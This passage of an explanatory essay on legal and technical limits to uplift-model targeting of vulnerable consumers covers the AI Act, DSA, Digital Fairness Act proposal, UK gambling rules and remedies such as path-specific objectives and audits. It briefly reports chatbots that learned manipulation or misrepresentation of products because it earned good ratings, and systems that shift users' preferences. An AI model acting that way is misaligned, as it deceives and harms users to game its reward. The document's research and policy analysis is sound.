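3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
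4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. It doesn't require proof that the person's ability to decide was impaired, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

The third condition describes a persuadable. A company that has run a randomized experiment therefore already has evidence on part of that condition, at least for groups. But many persuadables are responding to something useful, so separating good influence from bad depends mostly on the other conditions.

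The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how it reads these terms. They aren't binding, as *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out. On the disputed question of intention, the guidelines state that a system can break the first ban even if no human meant it to manipulate anyone, for instance because it learned that manipulation earns good ratings in training. Something very similar happened with the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained. However, the guidelines excuse manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent likely harm. Several safeguards in that experiment looked reasonable but failed, so whether a provider is excused will depend heavily on what counts as appropriate.

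The second ban covers fewer vulnerabilities than critics of targeting usually have in mind. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness can't, because anyone may experience it. Exploiting loneliness could still break the first ban. The article doesn't mention addiction, so a compulsive gambler would have to argue that the disorder is a disability, or that the debts it caused are the relevant situation.

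### A model with no vulnerability label

Suppose the shop with 10,000 customers fills its list with compulsive buyers, using a model whose data has no column for compulsive buying. The missing column isn't a defence in itself, since both bans cover effects as well as aims. It is harder to say whether the shop "exploits" a vulnerability it hasn't identified.

The European Commission considers it exploitation to target desperate people in low-income postcodes with adverts for predatory loans, even though a postcode is only a proxy. It does not consider it exploitation to target people by their phone model, the size of their city or how often they travel, because those facts don't single out people in a specific situation.

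An uplift model can combine many facts of the second kind. Suppose three signs each appear in 60% of compulsive buyers and 20% of other customers, independently within each group. Among customers with a given sign, 25% are compulsive buyers. Among the roughly 288 customers with all three, 216 are compulsive buyers, or 75%. An authority that examined each sign separately might see only harmless facts, such as a phone model, and miss that the score built from them identifies compulsive buyers quite well.

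Under the guidelines, it is also not automatically exploitation when a system affects disadvantaged people more because of biased training data. It is exploitation if the company knows the system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause harm, but doesn't correct it. A company that finds this problem in its list and carries on is therefore in a worse legal position than one that never checked. A company that never checked still faces some legal risk, because the guidelines also cover harm it could reasonably have foreseen, but the rule gives companies little incentive to check.

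The shop's best defence is that the bans require significant harm, and an unwanted pair of shoes is a small loss. But the guidelines count cumulative effects, the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are, so a casino or a high-cost lender using the same method would be more likely to violate the bans. The guidelines also say that authorities should read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. On balance, the shop probably wouldn't violate them, but the casino might. The phone company that avoided calling customers on poor plans almost certainly wouldn't, since not calling people didn't distort their behaviour.

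### Platforms and shops

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform may not show adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or ethnic origin. The list of sensitive data doesn't include debt, bereavement or loneliness. The platform also may not show adverts based on profiling to anyone it is reasonably certain is a minor.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026) notes that the EU's highest court now also treats data as sensitive if someone could infer a sensitive characteristic from it with enough likelihood. On that view, a score that mostly picks out people with a gambling disorder could be health data, even if its makers think of it as a sales forecast. It is unclear how likely the inference must be. In the shop, 33% of late-night browsers and 75% of customers with all three signs are compulsive buyers, and a court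 could reasonably treat those two cases differently.

These limits apply only to platforms, meaning services that host and spread what other people post or sell. They cover adverts on Facebook but not a bookmaker's emails to its own customers.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers every business that sells to the public. It forbids practices that are likely to lead the average consumer into a decision they wouldn't otherwise make. If a practice mainly affects a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader should have foreseen this, authorities judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. The directive is easier to use than the AI Act because no one has to prove significant harm. But an uplift model may select a group that is hard to call clearly identifiable, such as people who share three signs nobody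 would think to combine.

The directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances. One is rushing people by falsely telling them that an offer is available only for a very limited time. The countdown clock that resets at zero is therefore already illegal in the EU. A regulator can act against it without asking who saw it, why they responded or whether they were vulnerable.

### The Digital Fairness Act, as proposed

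On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the member states still have to take their positions. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

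Article 10 would ban every trader, not just platforms, from using an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its blacklist covers ten designs, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The article would address many of the dark patterns described earlier, as well as treatments that work mainly through v, regardless of who receives them.

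The proposal is more cautious about selection. Article 12 would extend the DSA's two limits on advert profiling to other traders. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in Article 12. The omission is odd, because the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists online profiling that exploits vulnerabilities among the reasons for acting. Osborne Clarke's law firm page *Digital Regulation*, written before the proposal, also described the Commission as worried about adverts that use information on people's emotional or financial distress.

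Even the wider ban might have missed effect targeting if it covered only companies that use information about vulnerability, because an uplift model needs only information about who responds.

Article 13 would ban some harmful personalised pricing when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or is vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to process any extra data to find out, which protects customers' privacy but again gives traders a reason to avoid knowing.

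The definition of a vulnerable consumer would also change to include people affected by a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair their judgment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and not only from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, stresses that ordinary circumstances such as financial pressure, exhaustion, distress and loneliness can all change how someone responds. The wording would probably cover a recent bereavement. It is much less certain to cover being tired and short of money, although a company can use an uplift model to profit from either situation.

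For autoplay, endless scrolling and similar features, the proposal mostly requires an off switch. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly out of concern for business models. Domínguez de Olazábal compares this to cookie banners, which leave people to protect themselves against practices that companies design and test. The comparison seems fair, because the experiments on defaults showed that people who struggle with a decision are the most likely to leave a setting unchanged.

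### British gambling rules

Britain's gambling rules go further by requiring companies to stop marketing to particular customers. Under the Gambling Commission's licence conditions, an online operator must watch for signs of harm, such as changes in how much someone spends and how long they play. If the signs are strong, it must use automated processes to quickly block marketing and new bonuses for that customer. An operator must also check for public signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, once a customer's net deposits pass £150 in 30 days.

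Operators define "strong indicators" in their own procedures, which is a weak point, as RTM's case showed.

Customers can also exclude themselves through GAMSTOP, a national scheme covering all licensed online operators. Those operators must refuse the person's bets and stop marketing to them for at least six months. The person can't cancel early, so the exclusion holds even if they change their mind, unlike an ordinary marketing preference. However, the scheme only helps gamblers who have recognised their problem and acted on it.

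Other rules restrict what is offered rather than who receives it. Since January 2026, operators may not make customers stake a bonus more than ten times before withdrawing their winnings. This limit helps customers nobody has flagged, including those who hide their difficulties well.

### Removing data and excluding people

For a company that wants or has to avoid exploiting people, the simplest step is to delete any data that reveal vulnerability, but the remaining data can act as proxies, just as they can when a company deletes race or sex. If the shop deletes one of the three signs above, half of the customers with both remaining signs are still compulsive buyers. A company also can't find every proxy by reading column names, because even a favourite colour served as a cue for Williams and colleagues' chatbot.

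The alternative is to identify vulnerable people and leave them out. With 1,000 contacts and a perfect flag, the shop would give up 70% of its gain, since the sales gained would fall from 200 to 60. The loss is proportionally smaller with a larger budget:

| Customers contacted | Sales gained with no rule | Sales gained with compulsive buyers excluded | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 70% |
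| 4,000 | 380 | 200 | 47% |
| Everyone allowed | 470 | 270 | 43% |

A company is unlikely to accept losses like these voluntarily if its competitors don't. But even under the rule, effect targeting gains 60 sales, three times the 20 that propensity targeting gained with the same budget. The invented figures also make the loss unusually large. If compulsive buyers responded only slightly more than undecided customers did, leaving them out would reduce sales very little.

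Real flags make mistakes, and targeting by effect tends to select the compulsive buyers they miss. Suppose the flag catches 80% of compulsive buyers and wrongly catches 10% of everyone else. It removes 800 compulsive buyers and 900 other customers, so more than half of the people it excludes aren't compulsive buyers. The 200 it misses still have the largest effects, so a shop that ranks by effect will put all of them at the top of its list. They make up 20% of the 1,000 contacts, twice the share of compulsive buyers in the population, and the shop gains 88 sales. A filter that works well on a random mailing list can therefore do much worse when an uplift model chooses whom to contact.

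Exclusion also requires someone to infer who is vulnerable, and keeping a record of those people carries risks. GAMSTOP suggests a way to limit these risks. It holds the register, and an operator that sends in a customer's details learns only whether to exclude that person. A shop could similarly let an outside body hold the flags, though this is easier when people have put themselves on a register than when a model has flagged them.

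### Choosing a later outcome

A company could change Y instead of deciding whom to exclude. The shop might count only purchases that customers have kept, and don't regret, after 60 days. Let ρ be the share of the extra sales that buyers later regret. The effect on purchases that buyers don't regret is then τ(1 − ρ). A stricter version counts each regretted sale as a loss the size of a sale, which gives τ(1 − 2ρ).

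Suppose undecided customers regret 10% of their extra purchases. Their effect of 6 points falls to 5.4 on the first measure and 4.8 on the second. For compulsive buyers, it depends on how many they regret:

| Extra purchases that compulsive buyers regret | Counting only purchases without regret | Also counting regretted purchases as losses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 points | 8 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 0 points |
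| 80% | 4 points | −12 points |

The first measure only ignores regretted purchases, and the treatment produces so many extra purchases among compulsive buyers that they stay at the top of the list unless they regret over 73% of them. On the second measure, the threshold is 38%.

This remedy has the large advantage of not needing a label for vulnerability, but it requires good measurements of regret. Refunds are a poor measure when people are ashamed to ask for them, and a gambler can't return a lost bet. Surveys can measure regret more directly, but many people won't answer them. Waiting longer to measure regret catches more harm, including some from products whose superficial appeal fades slowly, but it slows the system down.

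*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this to chatbots. Shopping assistants trained on customers' immediate ratings learned to misrepresent what products could do. Assistants were more truthful and more useful to customers when raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving the ratings used in training. The method depends on how well the simulation covers the consequences that matter. If it leaves out the credit-card bill, for example, the ratings won't reflect regret about the expense.

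### Penalizing changes in what people want

A system can also raise its score by changing people's preferences until they want what it offers. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting such changes before a system goes live. They train a model of users on past behaviour, use it to predict how preferences would develop under a new policy, and compare that with how they would develop under a policy considered safe. In simplified form, the system then maximizes

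expected engagement − λ · D(preferences under the new policy, preferences under the safe policy),

where D measures the distance between the two and λ sets the size of the penalty. In simulations, systems trained with a penalty of this kind avoided manipulating users while still engaging them.

The baseline determines what the penalty counts as manipulation. If the safe policy is to leave people alone, the system is penalized for helping a patient care about her blood pressure. Preferences are also hard to observe, so the penalty depends on a model that infers them from clicks.

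The penalty has a more basic gap when applied to effect targeting. A message can trigger a compulsion to buy or a craving to gamble that a person already has without changing it, so D is close to zero while τ is large. The penalty therefore suits a system that gradually makes people dependent, but offers much less protection to people who were vulnerable before the system targeted them.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare several objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change. They find that each objective either leaves an incentive for unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that the right formula will settle which influences are acceptable.

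### Blocking one route to the reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) let the designer mark as "delicate" a part of the world that the system shouldn't use as a means to its goal. The system then gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

Let M be a customer's craving, and let Y(a, M) be what the customer does given treatment a and craving M. M(1) is the craving with the message and M(0) the craving without it. The ordinary effect is

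E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))],

and the path-specific effect is

E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))].

The second expression is the effect the message would have if it left the craving unchanged. In the shop, this means keeping r and dropping v. Compulsive buyers then score 5.4 points instead of 20, just below undecided customers, who score 6. With 1,000 contacts, the system picks only undecided customers, without identifying who is vulnerable.

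The result is worse with 4,000 contacts, because the shop then contacts all 1,000 compulsive buyers. They have the next-highest score after the 3,000 undecided customers, well ahead of committed customers on 2. The message still moves them by 20 points, and the objective ignores 14.6 of those points rather than penalizing them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method removes the incentive to influence the delicate state, so it works best when that state is stable enough to withstand unintended influence, and a craving that any casino advert can set off is not that stable.

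The path-specific effect is also harder to estimate than τ. No one can both receive the message and have the craving they would have had without it, so even a randomized experiment doesn't measure Y(1, M(0)) directly. The three-group test described earlier, with a plain offer and a resetting clock, avoids this problem only if the plain offer doesn't change cravings.

*MONA*, a related 2025 method by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, trains an AI agent to do well only on its current step, while an overseer scores how sensible that step looks for the future. The agent gets no reward for a plan whose benefit comes several steps later unless the overseer approves of the steps themselves. A chatbot trained this way would gain nothing by making a user dependent today so that she gives higher ratings next month. It could still gain by flattering her today if the overseer likes flattery or can't recognise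 it.

### Auditing the list

None of these remedies is reliable enough to take on trust, so someone needs to check who ends up on the list. The basic comparison is

concentration = share of vulnerable people among those contacted / share among everyone the company could have contacted.

A value of 1 means vulnerable people are as common on the list as in the population. The shop's original list has a value of 10, because everyone on it is a compulsive buyer and only a tenth of all customers are. When the shop could see only who browsed late at night, the value was about 3.3.

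The company doesn't have to know who is vulnerable for an auditor to calculate this. The auditor can draw one random sample from the contact list and another from all eligible customers, then give both a confidential questionnaire, such as an established screening test for compulsive buying or problem gambling. To detect a list that is 20% vulnerable when the population is 10% vulnerable, with the usual 5% significance test and an 80% chance of success, the auditor needs about

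(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.10² ≈ 196

answers from each sample. That is tiny compared with the experiments needed to estimate effects. Detecting 12% against 10% takes about 3,800 from each.

Vulnerable people may be less willing to answer. If they respond half as often as others, a list that is 33% vulnerable would look 20% vulnerable and the population would look about 5% vulnerable, so the concentration on the list would still be obvious. The survey should go out soon after the contact, because distress and money trouble may have passed a month later.

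The auditor needs access to:

- the full list of eligible customers, including those the company chose to leave alone
- a log of who received which message, and when
- the model's scores, and a propensity ranking of the same people for comparison
- the random assignments and outcomes from the company's experiments
- permission to contact customers

The propensity ranking would allow the direct test that research on commerce still lacks. Looking at the bottom of the effect ranking would show whether the company withholds useful contact from people who are overpaying.

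Outsiders can rarely get all this. The DSA lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, but it doesn't require ordinary retailers or bookmakers to share theirs. Access to a platform's data also wouldn't usually include permission to survey its users. A regulator with investigative powers is in a better position to get what's needed.

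A high concentration doesn't prove wrongdoing. Singapore's blood-pressure programme would score well above 1 if it enrolled the patients it helps most, and so would a charity advertising debt advice. The auditor therefore also has to check how the message affects the vulnerable people on the list, using a later outcome or a comparison with a plain version of the offer.

### Paternalism

Rules like these can seem condescending. A compulsive buyer may need shoes, and leaving her off the list means she pays full price while others get a discount. A lender that excludes everyone in financial trouble may also exclude people who would save money by moving an expensive debt to a cheaper loan. Adults are generally entitled to make unwise decisions, as the Court of Appeal said when it rejected RTM's case on consent.

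Part of the reply is that the rules restrain the sender. The compulsive buyer can still go to the shop whenever she likes, and in the example 30% of such customers buy without any message. She just doesn't get a message that the shop chose to send because people like her find it hard to resist.

The European Commission says that the AI Act's bans don't affect systems that support older or disabled people, or banking services that consider a customer's age or economic situation in order to protect them. The technology industry doesn't seem to reject the general aim, at least in public. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, accepts in *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) that vulnerable consumers need special attention.

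A rule can often ban the pressure tactic and still allow the offer. Suppose the shop must drop the resetting clock but may send the plain voucher to anyone, and that the clock had not increased sales to other customers. With 1,000 contacts, the shop picks the undecided and gains 60 sales, the same as if it had to exclude compulsive buyers. With 4,000 contacts, it gains 234 sales, compared with 200 under exclusion, because compulsive buyers can receive the voucher too. When the harm comes from a tactic like this, banning the tactic is better than excluding people, because nobody has to be flagged or miss a discount because of a diagnosis.

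That doesn't work when the offer itself is the problem, as with free casino chips. The operator then has to exclude people, and a gambler flagged by mistake loses something he may enjoy. The operator could let flagged customers ask for their offers back after several weeks. Those flagged by mistake would lose little, and those flagged during a binge would get the offers back only if they still wanted them after it ended, as some undoubtedly would.
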